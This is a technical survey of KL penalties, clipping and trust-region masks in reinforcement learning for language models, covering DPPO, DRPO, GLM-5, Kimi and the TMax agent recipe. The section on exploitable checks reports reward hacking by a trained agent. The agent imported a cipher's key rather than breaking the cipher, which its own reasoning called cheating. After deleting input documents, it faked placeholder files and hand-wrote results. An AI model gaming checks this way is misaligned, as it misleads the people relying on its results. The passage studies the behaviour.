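Limits on each update do not limit the total distance from the starting model, because each update is measured from the policy that sampled the latest batch. If each round of training raises a token's probability by a factor of 1.2, the most that the clip encourages, a token that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.006 after 10 rounds, 0.04 after 20 and 0.24 after 30. The 38th round can take it almost to 1.

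At that point the reverse KL from the original distribution at this prefix is about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, although in each round the policy diverged from that round's sampling policy by no more than about 0.16 nats. A penalty with a fixed reference applies to the full distance in every round. At β = 0.1, it would subtract 0.69 from the reward at the token's final probability, so the token would stay at that probability only if this raised the reward by more than 0.69.

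This is a worst case, since real updates rarely push the same token's probability in the same direction 38 times in a row. But a training run may contain thousands of updates, and clipping does not stop changes in the same direction from accumulating.

A reference penalty, by contrast, discourages distance from the starting model but does not directly stop a single bad update from moving the policy a long way. It can still help, as it did in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs.

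### What the ratio misses

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which a clip of 0.2 allows even though 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. If it rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the ratio is 10 and PPO clips it, although less than 0.01% of the probability has moved.

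The ratio gives the total variation only on average. Half the expected value of $|w_t-1|$ over tokens drawn from the sampling policy is exactly the total variation, so PPO in effect estimates it from one sample. In the first example, suppose the lost probability is spread over all the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The total variation is then 0.19, but 99% of samples give an estimate of 0.096 and the remaining 1% give 9.5.

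This noise affects rare tokens most, and some of them matter for reasoning. According to *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026), a documentation page for the training library verl, the tokens that GRPO clips most often include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus".

The DAPO recipe raised the upper clip from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, so that the probability of unlikely tokens could rise more in each round. The difference in one round is small, since a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. But it compounds over many rounds, and the token in the earlier example needs 28 rounds instead of 38.

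Qi and colleagues tested which side of the clip matters by removing its limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, starting from DAPO's settings on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy's outputs varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then the policy lost its randomness and the reward fell. Removing both worked best. These results only partly support DAPO's reasoning, because letting the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall faster seems to have mattered more for speed than letting them rise faster.

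GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, so the clip keeps or drops all of the response's tokens together. *DCPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that GSPO excluded more than 11% of tokens on one Qwen2.5 model and more than 15% on another, far more than methods that clip each token separately.

CISPO caps the importance weight $w_t$ at $C$ instead of dropping the token from the gradient. Each token contributes $\min(w_t,C)\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, with the capped weight treated as a constant, so a token still contributes a gradient in the same direction even after its probability has changed a lot. This keeps the gradient from rare tokens but removes the trust region.

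### When two engines run the same model

Even without staleness, the sampling policy can differ from the policy being trained. Large systems generate text with an inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as Megatron. The two engines load the same parameters but use different numerical routines, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which makes nominally on-policy training slightly off-policy.

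*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that the problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A rounding error can change which subnetworks a token passes through, and the difference then affects every later layer. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the mismatch can crash a run after several days if nothing is done to remedy it.

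Importance sampling can correct for this with the ratio $k=p/q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the training and inference engines give the sampled token. Yu and colleagues show that

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where ε is the difference between the engines' log-odds for that token. Suppose the odds differ by a factor of two, so $e^{\varepsilon}=2$. A token with $p=0.99$ has a ratio of 1.01, but one with $p=0.01$ has a ratio of 1.99. The disagreement is equally large in both cases, yet a fixed limit on the ratio would mostly affect the unlikely token.

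Exact correction is unbiased but very noisy. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, the theoretical bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large with exact correction as without it. Most methods therefore accept some bias. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps $k$ at a fixed value, while IcePop gives a token zero weight if $k$ falls outside a fixed interval. Yu and colleagues' method caps $k$ at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which sets a tighter limit for more likely tokens. It had the best average score among the methods they compared on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

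*Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, compared IcePop with TIS on a smaller model, where IcePop scored about 6% higher in relative terms on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. On Ring-1T, the gap between the engines and the size of the gradients grew rapidly under plain GRPO, and IcePop largely prevented this. INTELLECT-3's developers also masked tokens, because capped weights still let through noisy updates from tokens with extreme ratios. They discarded a whole response if any token's ratio fell below a threshold of 0.00001.

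Developers can also reduce the mismatch itself by using higher numerical precision or by making both engines use the same subnetworks. Many recipes still include token masking because these fixes may depend on particular hardware or software.

### Masking by divergence

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which changes how PPO measures distance from the sampling policy. Like PPO, DPPO drops a token only if the update would move its probability further from the sampling policy's. It replaces PPO's test of distance with a check that the divergence between the two policies at that prefix already exceeds a threshold δ. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\mathrm{old}}|$. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed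 about the same.

With δ = 0.15, DPPO stops the fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 partway and allows the rise from 0.00001 to 0.0001. It also lets rare tokens gain probability much faster over several rounds. A token that starts at 0.001 can approach certainty in seven rounds, compared with 38 under PPO's clip. Replacing the clip with DPPO therefore loosens the limit on the outputs that a reverse KL penalty would restrain most, which are those that the fixed reference almost never produces.

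Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should eventually solve them all, and DPPO came close. CISPO and plain importance sampling, neither of which has a trust region, collapsed as the mismatch between the engines grew. This happened even at a very low learning rate, so small steps alone were evidently not enough to keep training stable.

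Most of the damage came from a small share of updates, at most 0.5%, that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rated response by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates was enough to stabilize the otherwise unconstrained method, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. Qi and colleagues suggest that punishing a token to which the model assigns high probability can damage what the model has learned.

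Results also depended on which copy of the model the trust region was centered on. Many open-source systems recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training engine and measure the ratio from those. When Qi and colleagues did this in DPPO, training collapsed. They recommend using the probabilities that the inference engine recorded, which also reduces training compute by about 25%. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found only a slight drop in performance from recomputing, so the severity probably depends on the setup.

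In five larger experiments on mathematics, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's clip and reached higher scores. It also raised a learned reward faster in two RLHF experiments. One of the resulting models won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of chat responses, which suggests that its gain in reward did not come only from exploiting the reward model.

Later papers question other parts of the rule. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* derives a new test of direction from the divergence. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position, although in Qi and colleagues' proof a change to an early token matters more because it affects all the tokens that follow.

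### Smooth penalties on each update

A mask switches a token's gradient off abruptly and never pulls the token back. Several of DPPO's developers addressed this in June 2026. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the mask with a quadratic penalty, in a method they call DRPO. The penalty multiplies each token's usual gradient by

$$1\mp\frac{|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\mathrm{old}}|}{\delta},$$

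with a minus sign if the update moves the token away from the sampling policy and a plus sign if it moves the token back. The push away weakens as the token approaches the boundary δ and reverses beyond it.

DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods in all six main experiments, which covered models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and several levels of numerical precision. GRPO often collapsed at low precision. Training with no trust region did well in some settings but deteriorated in three of the six. With Qwen3-4B-Base, its accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

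The reported settings make the explanation less convincing than the results. Yao and colleagues set δ to 12.5, but a probability cannot change by more than 1, so by their formula the multiplier stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and the gradient never reverses. Either the software defines the threshold differently, or a very slight adjustment was enough to produce the results. Tuning also matters, since DPPO performed about as well as DRPO in one low-precision setting once DPPO's threshold was 0.6 instead of 0.15.

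Yao and colleagues also tried an ordinary KL penalty toward the sampling policy, which did worse than DRPO in all six experiments. They attribute this to the penalty's gradient, which depends on the probability ratio and therefore has the same weakness as PPO's clip. This is evidence against limiting updates in this way, but none of these comparisons tested a penalty toward a fixed reference.

Çağatan and colleagues varied both constraints. Their method, CFPO, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty on the ratio, $|A|(w_t-1)^2/2\epsilon$. They used RLHF to train a Llama 3 8B model with and without the OpenRLHF library's default reference penalty, and used the IFEval test to measure how well it followed precise instructions. The model scored 59.6 before reinforcement learning.

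| Limit on each update | With reference penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | 47.0 | 44.1 |
| Quadratic penalty (CFPO) | 55.6 | 54.2 |

Changing the limit on each update preserved far more of this ability than adding the reference penalty did. A stronger reference penalty might have narrowed the difference, so the table does not establish which constraint is better in general. It shows that a better limit on each update can reduce side effects that people often expect the reference penalty to prevent.

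Yao and colleagues found the same quadratic penalty on the ratio unstable, especially at low precision. Çağatan and colleagues ran their mathematics experiments on smaller models without a mixture of experts. The engines usually agree better on such models, which may explain why the results differ.

The choice of algorithm may also matter less in a full-scale recipe than in these comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new algorithm after pretraining and attributes essentially all the gains at that stage to better data and training environments.

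### The masks in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model for coding and agent tasks, describes a reasoning stage with two limits on updates and no KL penalty toward a reference model. IcePop drops a token if the training and inference engines assign it probabilities that differ by more than a factor of two. A PPO clip with DAPO's values of 0.2 and 0.28 then limits the change from the old policy to the new one. Because this stage trains only on responses from the current policy, the clip should rarely take effect, leaving IcePop to do most of the limiting.

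GLM-5 also needed a fix to its attention mechanism, which selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each token. The fast software for this selection did not always choose the same positions, and performance dropped drastically after a few training steps. A slower routine that always makes the same selection solved the problem.

In agent tasks, the system may update the model while a long task is still running, so several versions can generate parts of the same transcript. This adds staleness to the engine mismatch. Keeping all those versions to recompute their probabilities would be impractical, so GLM-5's developers compare each token's probability under the current policy with the one recorded when the token was generated. The resulting ratio covers both staleness and engine mismatch. They drop every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval, and discard a transcript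 if its oldest part comes from a version too far behind the current one.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a method that uses no importance weights. On mathematics problems, it beat GRPO under engine mismatch and kept its performance as the sampling policy grew older.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a Moonshot AI model, also describes a mask on the ratio between the new and old policies. Unlike PPO's clip, the mask applies regardless of the sign of the advantage, so it drops even updates that would move a token's probability back toward the sampling policy. The developers found it essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

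Kimi K2.5's objective also subtracts $\tau(\log w_t)^2$ for each token, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This term is twice the k2 estimator, which, when used in the loss on fresh responses, has the same gradient as a reverse KL penalty. But the ratio $w_t$ compares the policy with the copy that generated the current batch, so the penalty limits each update without keeping the model near its starting point.

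## Why many reasoning recipes dropped the reference penalty

Many developers of reasoning models and agents, including Kimi K2.5's, do not penalize distance from a fixed reference model. The penalty was still standard when training with verifiable rewards began, and Tulu 3 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero used it. During 2025, one group after another dropped it. They argued that long reasoning has to depart from the starting distribution, that a correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned reward, that the penalty limits exploration, and that the reference model takes up memory.

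### Which recipes kept the penalty

The penalty was already weak when groups removed it. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives the KL coefficient β as 0.001 for R1-Zero. When the policy favors a token more than the reference does, GRPO's k3 loss pulls back with a strength of at most 0.001, while advantages are around 1 in size. The pull reaches 1 only when a token is a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the reference. It can still add up over many updates because, unlike advantages, it doesn't partly cancel across responses, but DeepSeek limited this buildup by replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

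Three projects dropped the reference penalty in early 2025, all training base models directly. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO, DAPO used a modified GRPO, and Dr. GRPO removed two normalizations from GRPO along with the KL term. Mistral followed in June with Magistral. GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", according to their report, as quoted by Lambert. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried a small penalty in *Tmax*, a recipe for command-line agents, and then set β to zero.

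DeepSeek kept the reference penalty in DeepSeek-V3.2. The training objective includes the corrected k3 estimate of the KL divergence from a reference model, and the penalty's strength varies by domain. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics.

### The disagreement about Kimi

Two sources from 2026 disagree about whether Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models with a KL penalty. In June, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that DeepSeek and Kimi both include a reverse-KL-style penalty or a per-token term that is essentially the same. In August, Lambert said in his course that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy.

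The term in question goes back to Kimi k1.5, from January 2025. Jiaqi (2025), in *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report*, a set of notes on that report's mathematics, states the objective relative to a "reference model" $\pi_{\theta_i}$. The subscript $i$ counts rounds of training. At the start of each round, Moonshot's developers take the current policy as the new reference, so it is the model that generates the responses for that round. *Kimi K2* (2025) has the same objective, in which training minimizes

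$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the responses to the prompt, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the square shows that each response moves the parameters along

$$\left(r-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta,$$

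up to a constant. The part with $r-\bar r$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The rest is the gradient of a reverse KL penalty toward the sampling policy. It is zero right after sampling, grows as the policy moves during the round, and starts again from zero in the next round.

A penalty toward the previous round's policy, with coefficient τ, does little to limit the total distance from the starting model, because successive rounds on the same rewards compound. If every round reached its target distribution exactly, a thousand rounds would end at the same distribution as a single penalty toward the starting model with β = τ/1000.

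Lambert is therefore right that no KL penalty ties these models to their starting points. But "no KL penalty" is too broad for K2 and *Kimi K2.5*, whose objectives contain a KL-like term. UK AISI is right about DeepSeek-V3.2 and about Kimi having such a term, but the term is not equivalent to a reference penalty. For *Kimi K3* (2026), Lambert describes a mask on the log-ratio between the training and sampling policies.

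Moonshot did use another kind of anchoring for K2. To prevent forgetting, it added next-token training on hand-picked examples to the reinforcement learning objective. This resembles InstructGPT's pretraining term, which used ordinary pretraining text instead.

| Recipe | Penalty toward a reference model | Other limits on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | β = 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | Clip |
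| Kimi k1.5 (2025) | None | Penalty toward the sampling policy |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) | None | Clip |
| DAPO (2025) | None | Clip with a higher upper limit |
| Dr. GRPO (2025) | None | Clip |
| Magistral (2025) | None | Clip with a higher upper limit |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | None | Penalty toward the sampling policy; training on curated text |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Yes, with a strength that varies by domain | Clip and mask |
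| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | None | Penalty toward the sampling policy; mask |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None | IcePop and clip |
| TMax (2026) | None | DPPO mask |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | None, according to Lambert | Mask |

### Whether long reasoning requires distance

DAPO argues that a model learning to write long chains of thought can diverge far from its initial distribution, so there is no point in restraining it. Magistral gives nearly the opposite reason, that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, which makes the penalty look more useless than harmful.

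Neither observation shows that the policy has to move far from the reference. On a problem that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts, an always-correct policy can have a total KL as low as 6.9 nats, however long the solution. With β = 0.04 and the penalty in the reward, that subtracts 0.28 from a reward of 1. If the starting model sometimes writes good long solutions, the policy can in principle write them every time without moving far.

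Training rarely finds a policy that diverges so little. If the policy's style shifts slightly everywhere, by 0.01 nats per token, a response of 10,000 tokens has a total KL of 100 nats. At the same β, the penalty is then 4, four times the reward for a correct answer. For a response of 1,000 tokens, it would be only 0.4. A penalty in the reward can therefore discourage long responses simply because they are long. GRPO's original formulation mostly avoids this effect because it puts the penalty in the loss and averages it over the tokens of each response.

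Among the early recipes, Open-Reasoner-Zero tested the KL penalty most directly. It tried the penalty in the loss and in the reward, and found that training was most stable and final performance best without the penalty in either place. *Recent reasoning research*, a 2025 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that removing the penalty leaves a model freer to lengthen its responses and learn new behaviors. DAPO's published ablations add the recipe's other changes one at a time but do not isolate the KL term.

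Open-Reasoner-Zero is the most favorable case for removing the penalty, because it starts from a base model, which has the most to change and no instruction training to lose. Lambert agreed with removing the penalty for base models, but thought it might still help when training starts from an instruct model, one already taught to follow requests.

### Whether checks are harder to exploit

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training," which introduced Dr. GRPO, gives the clearest version of the argument for dropping the penalty. A reward model learns from comparisons of text that resembles the reference model's output, so its scores become unreliable as the policy moves away. A program that compares a final answer with the known one is equally accurate on unfamiliar text, so the reason for keeping the policy close to the reference model no longer applies.

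This holds well for competition mathematics but much less well for agents, and data from Ivison and colleagues show why. They generated 14,600 command-line tasks, each with an automatic test, and deliberately did not validate the tests. Their training discards any task on which every attempt in a group earns the same reward, and they expected this to filter out broken tasks. The filter removes tasks that no attempt can pass, but it keeps tasks that some attempts pass by doing only part of the work.

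The researchers later had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the whole set. It flagged 76% of the tasks because their tests were too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the job, and another 11% because the answer or the tests were available to the agent from the start. It found no problem with only 8%. These labels come from one model and may be too strict, but even if far fewer tasks were flawed, an agent would still have many to exploit. The researchers then used the same model to repair most of the flagged tasks and discarded the rest.

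They also looked for reward hacking by their trained 9-billion-parameter agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks, and found two clear cases. In one, the agent imported the key from a cipher's own code instead of breaking the cipher. It described this as cheating in its reasoning, then decided that the instructions did not forbid it. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, so they did not inflate the benchmark result.

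Flawed checks weaken the case for removing the penalty only if the penalty would have helped. Evidence that it helps was already mixed in 2022, even with learned rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that an explicit penalty widened the gap between the reward being optimized and a more trusted one, and set the penalty to zero in most of its reinforcement learning experiments. Not every later recipe that dropped the penalty had reliable checks, either. Kimi K2's training included open-ended tasks on which the model graded its own responses against written criteria.

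### Whether the penalty holds back exploration

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied exploration using a small language model and an arithmetic task. They pretrained the model to add numbers up to a certain length, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer ones. Most tokens in a solution were routine, but a few, which they called critical tokens, determined whether the answer was correct. The pretrained model was prone to errors at these tokens because it had not seen numbers that long.

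An ordinary KL penalty discourages departures from the pretrained model's choice at critical tokens just as it does elsewhere. "Ignore the KL Penalty!" (Vassoyan et al.) scales the penalty by the pretrained model's confidence, so the penalty is weaker where confidence is low and stays strong where it is high. This change made reinforcement learning more efficient. Despite its title, the paper supports making the penalty more selective rather than removing it, and the scaled penalty would still discourage corrections to the pretrained model's confident errors.

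The main difficulty is finding the right tokens, since the penalty for keeping them is small relative to the reward. Suppose the pretrained model gives the correct token a probability of 0.05. Raising it to 0.95, with the rest spread in the original proportions, adds 2.65 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.27, well below a reward of 1. But if a solution needs five such tokens in a row, the pretrained model produces all five only about once in three million attempts. Until one attempt succeeds, every response in a GRPO group has the same reward, so only the penalty moves the policy, and it undoes any chance drift toward the right tokens.

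A KL penalty may constrain exploration even when its coefficient is small. UK AISI cites Vassoyan and colleagues as showing that this can happen when the KL term contributes only 1% of the loss. In UK AISI's own runs on coding problems, with β = 0.02, the term contributed 2% to 3% of the loss.

The reference penalty can also help exploration. When a policy has nearly stopped producing a token, k3's gradient strongly raises that token's probability, which preserves alternatives the reward has not yet favored. NVIDIA's ProRL kept a penalty partly for this reason. However, weaker penalties did better in Shah and colleagues' comparisons, and in ordinary runs of moderate length the penalty usually lowers measured reward.

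### The trade-off in TMax

TMax is a harder test because its agents take many steps. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B for up to 500 updates, with 32 attempts per task and up to 64 tool calls per attempt. Training was asynchronous, and the model trained on responses generated up to four updates earlier. Runs often collapsed after about 300 updates. In pilot experiments, the instability grew when attempts had more than 10 turns and was absent when they had fewer than five.

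Ivison and colleagues report in a single sentence that adding a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward. They don't give the coefficient or the size of either effect, so a better-chosen β might have given a better tradeoff. A lower reward after a fixed number of updates can also mean that the model learns more slowly, not that its maximum reward is lower.

The researchers instead replaced GRPO's clip with DPPO's mask, raised the group size from 8 to 32, and computed the model's final layer at higher precision, which sharply reduced the mismatch between the training and inference engines. Lambert, one of the recipe's developers, concludes that when tasks are long and responses are stale, drift from the sampling policy matters more than drift from the starting model. This would explain the trade-off, because a reference penalty pulls the policy back after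 a bad update but resists good updates just as strongly, whereas a mask acts on the bad updates directly.

With β at zero, the agent's score rose from 41.9% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite. It also improved on tasks outside the training set. Its score rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME mathematics problems when it could use the command line. Qwen 3.5 9B had already been extensively post-trained, so these gains are some evidence against Lambert's earlier suggestion that such models may need the penalty. However, all of these tasks have checkable answers, and the researchers did not measure conversation or safety behavior.

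### What a second model costs

The reference model has to score every new response, so developers cannot compute its probabilities in advance. Keeping it loaded moderately increases memory use. Mixed-precision training with the common Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and a frozen copy for scoring adds 2 bytes per parameter. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the copy adds 18 gigabytes to the roughly 144 that training already uses.

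Scoring a response with the reference model takes one forward pass. Generating the response takes about as much arithmetic, and the training update takes about three times as much, so the reference model adds roughly a quarter to the total arithmetic. It usually adds a smaller fraction to the running time, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently.

Developers can avoid much of the extra memory a reference model needs. They can keep its frozen weights in CPU memory and load them onto the GPU only for scoring. If they train only small added matrices (LoRA adapters), they can recover the starting model by switching the adapters off, so they don't need a second copy. Saving memory is therefore a good reason to drop the penalty only if the penalty does nothing useful, which is how Magistral's developers justified dropping it.

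### Reasons to keep a penalty

The main argument for keeping the reference penalty is that it helps preserve abilities and traits the reward does not measure. A mathematics reward, for example, does not measure politeness or the ability to speak French. Dymetman points out that with β at zero, the objective makes no reference to the base model, so training can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. UK AISI adds that the penalty helps keep a model's reasoning readable. Without it, preserving such traits depends on the training data, the other limits on the policy, and whatever tendency reinforcement learning has to stay close to the base model by itself.

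A KL penalty can also stabilize training, but not every KL penalty anchors the model to a fixed reference. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its error rose during training. But those models were trained from scratch and had no reference model, so the penalty, with β = 0.04, measured distance from the policy that had generated the current responses. The experiment therefore supports limiting each update, but it doesn't test anchoring. Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs are better evidence for a reference penalty, since their penalty measured distance from a fixed model and training was unstable without it.

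Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, made the opposite simplification, removing GRPO's clip and probability ratio but keeping the reference penalty. Across five English mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B then averaged 38.3, against 37.3 with full GRPO, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 26.5, against 25.6. The differences are small, and the study did not test removing the penalty. The models' responses were at most 512 tokens long and came from the current policy, so clipping would have had little effect. In long, asynchronous agent training, responses are longer and can come from older versions of the policy, so clipping matters more. This may be why developers of such training dropped the reference penalty first.

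Closed laboratories seldom disclose whether they use a KL penalty, so this record comes almost entirely from open models. UK AISI notes that a KL penalty was part of early published work on PPO and on constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on written principles), but that current practice is not public. Golechha, Black and Bloom argue that a company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning should also report any KL penalty, because a penalty on reasoning tokens rewards some ways of reasoning over others.

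## How far reinforcement learning moves a model without a penalty

Even without a KL penalty (β = 0), a policy may stay close to its starting model, because reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own responses. Lambert calls this implicit regularization. Several experiments support the idea, but they show only a tendency and don't establish a limit on how far a policy can move.

### Why on-policy training favors nearby solutions

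A policy-gradient update can directly reinforce only responses that the policy has sampled. If the policy almost never samples a particular correct response, training can raise that response's probability only as a side effect of updates on other responses, because they share parameters. Meanwhile, training reinforces the correct responses that the policy already samples fairly often.

Supervised fine-tuning has no such preference. In the earlier example with three completions, B and C are both correct, and the reference produces B 9% of the time and C 1%. If a teacher always answers C, fine-tuning on its answers moves the model 4.61 nats from the reference. Reinforcement learning without a penalty mostly reinforces B. By Sinha and colleagues' equations, the policy's KL from the reference is 2.31 nats when it succeeds 99% of the time, and the minimum for any policy with that success rate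 is 2.22. Training has nearly eliminated C by then, but this adds little KL because C was already rare.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a stronger result for binary rewards. They model training as repeatedly sampling responses from the policy, keeping the correct ones, and refitting the policy to them. Under their assumptions, this process converges to whichever always-correct policy has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The proof requires each refit to be nearly complete, whereas real training takes a small step and samples again. It also requires the family of policies to have a geometric property that neural networks generally lack, as the researchers acknowledge.

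### Forgetting in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use with GRPO, a binary reward and no KL penalty. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on worked answers to the same prompts. The mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and coding.

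As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

One experiment tested what predicts forgetting, using a toy problem small enough to train hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, so that any even digit was a correct label for an even one, and likewise for odd digits. It was then trained further on the digits alone, and forgetting was measured as the accuracy it lost on clothing. A quadratic fit to the forward KL from the starting model, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for reverse KL and at most 0.58 for measures of how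 far the weights had moved.

For the language models, the corresponding fit was 0.71. Lambert's lecture cites only the 0.96, without mentioning that it comes from the toy problem.

Two further tests suggest that the output distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it. In the toy problem, the researchers calculated which always-correct distribution was closest to the starting model's, and fine-tuned on labels drawn from it. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

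Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two main ways: it trains on fresh samples from the policy, and it pushes down wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | Learns only from good answers | Also pushes down bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own fresh samples | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

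The two methods in the top row behaved alike, as did the two in the bottom row. At the same accuracy, the top-row methods forgot less and moved less in KL. The source of the samples, rather than the negative examples, therefore explains the difference.

### A weaker link between KL and forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen instruct models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. On Countdown, supervised fine-tuning raised the 8B Llama model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points and slightly raised the average on other tasks.

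The main GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Repeating them with β = 0 gave about the same balance of learning and forgetting, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty was evidently not the main reason the models kept their abilities at this strength and over two passes through the data.

One of their baselines, which complicates the theory, fine-tuned the starting model on its own correct responses, out of five sampled per prompt. In principle, this trains the model toward the reference conditioned on success, which is the always-correct policy closest to the reference. But the 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training this way on general knowledge. Repeated training on a small fixed sample probably pulls the model toward those particular responses instead of the distribution they came from. When the researchers drew new samples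 at the start of each pass, the Qwen models they tested forgot little or nothing. The training data therefore has to be refreshed as the policy changes, but not at every update.

They also measured forward KL from the starting model on the new task. Its correlation with forgetting across models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. The table shows some cases where KL and forgetting did not match.

| Model and training method | New task | Forward KL | Points lost on other tasks |
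|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, fixed samples from the starting model | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | General knowledge | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | Countdown | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 1B, supervised fine-tuning | Countdown | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |

The Qwen model with a KL of 3.0 forgot far more than the Llama model with a KL of 70.6. Differences between the tasks, such as answer length, may explain part of this, but KL on the training task does not reliably show how a model has changed elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change more directly by comparing models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against its starting point, and a fine-tuned model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

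On-policy training can also cause forgetting. In a simulation with simple bell curves, when Chen, Razin and colleagues moved the new task further from anything the starting policy produced, reinforcement learning began to erase the old behavior too.

### When the rules change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on one version of a task damages performance on another. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to navigate city streets from text descriptions using compass directions such as "north", then tested it with relative directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy with relative directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to answer in compass directions whatever the instructions said.

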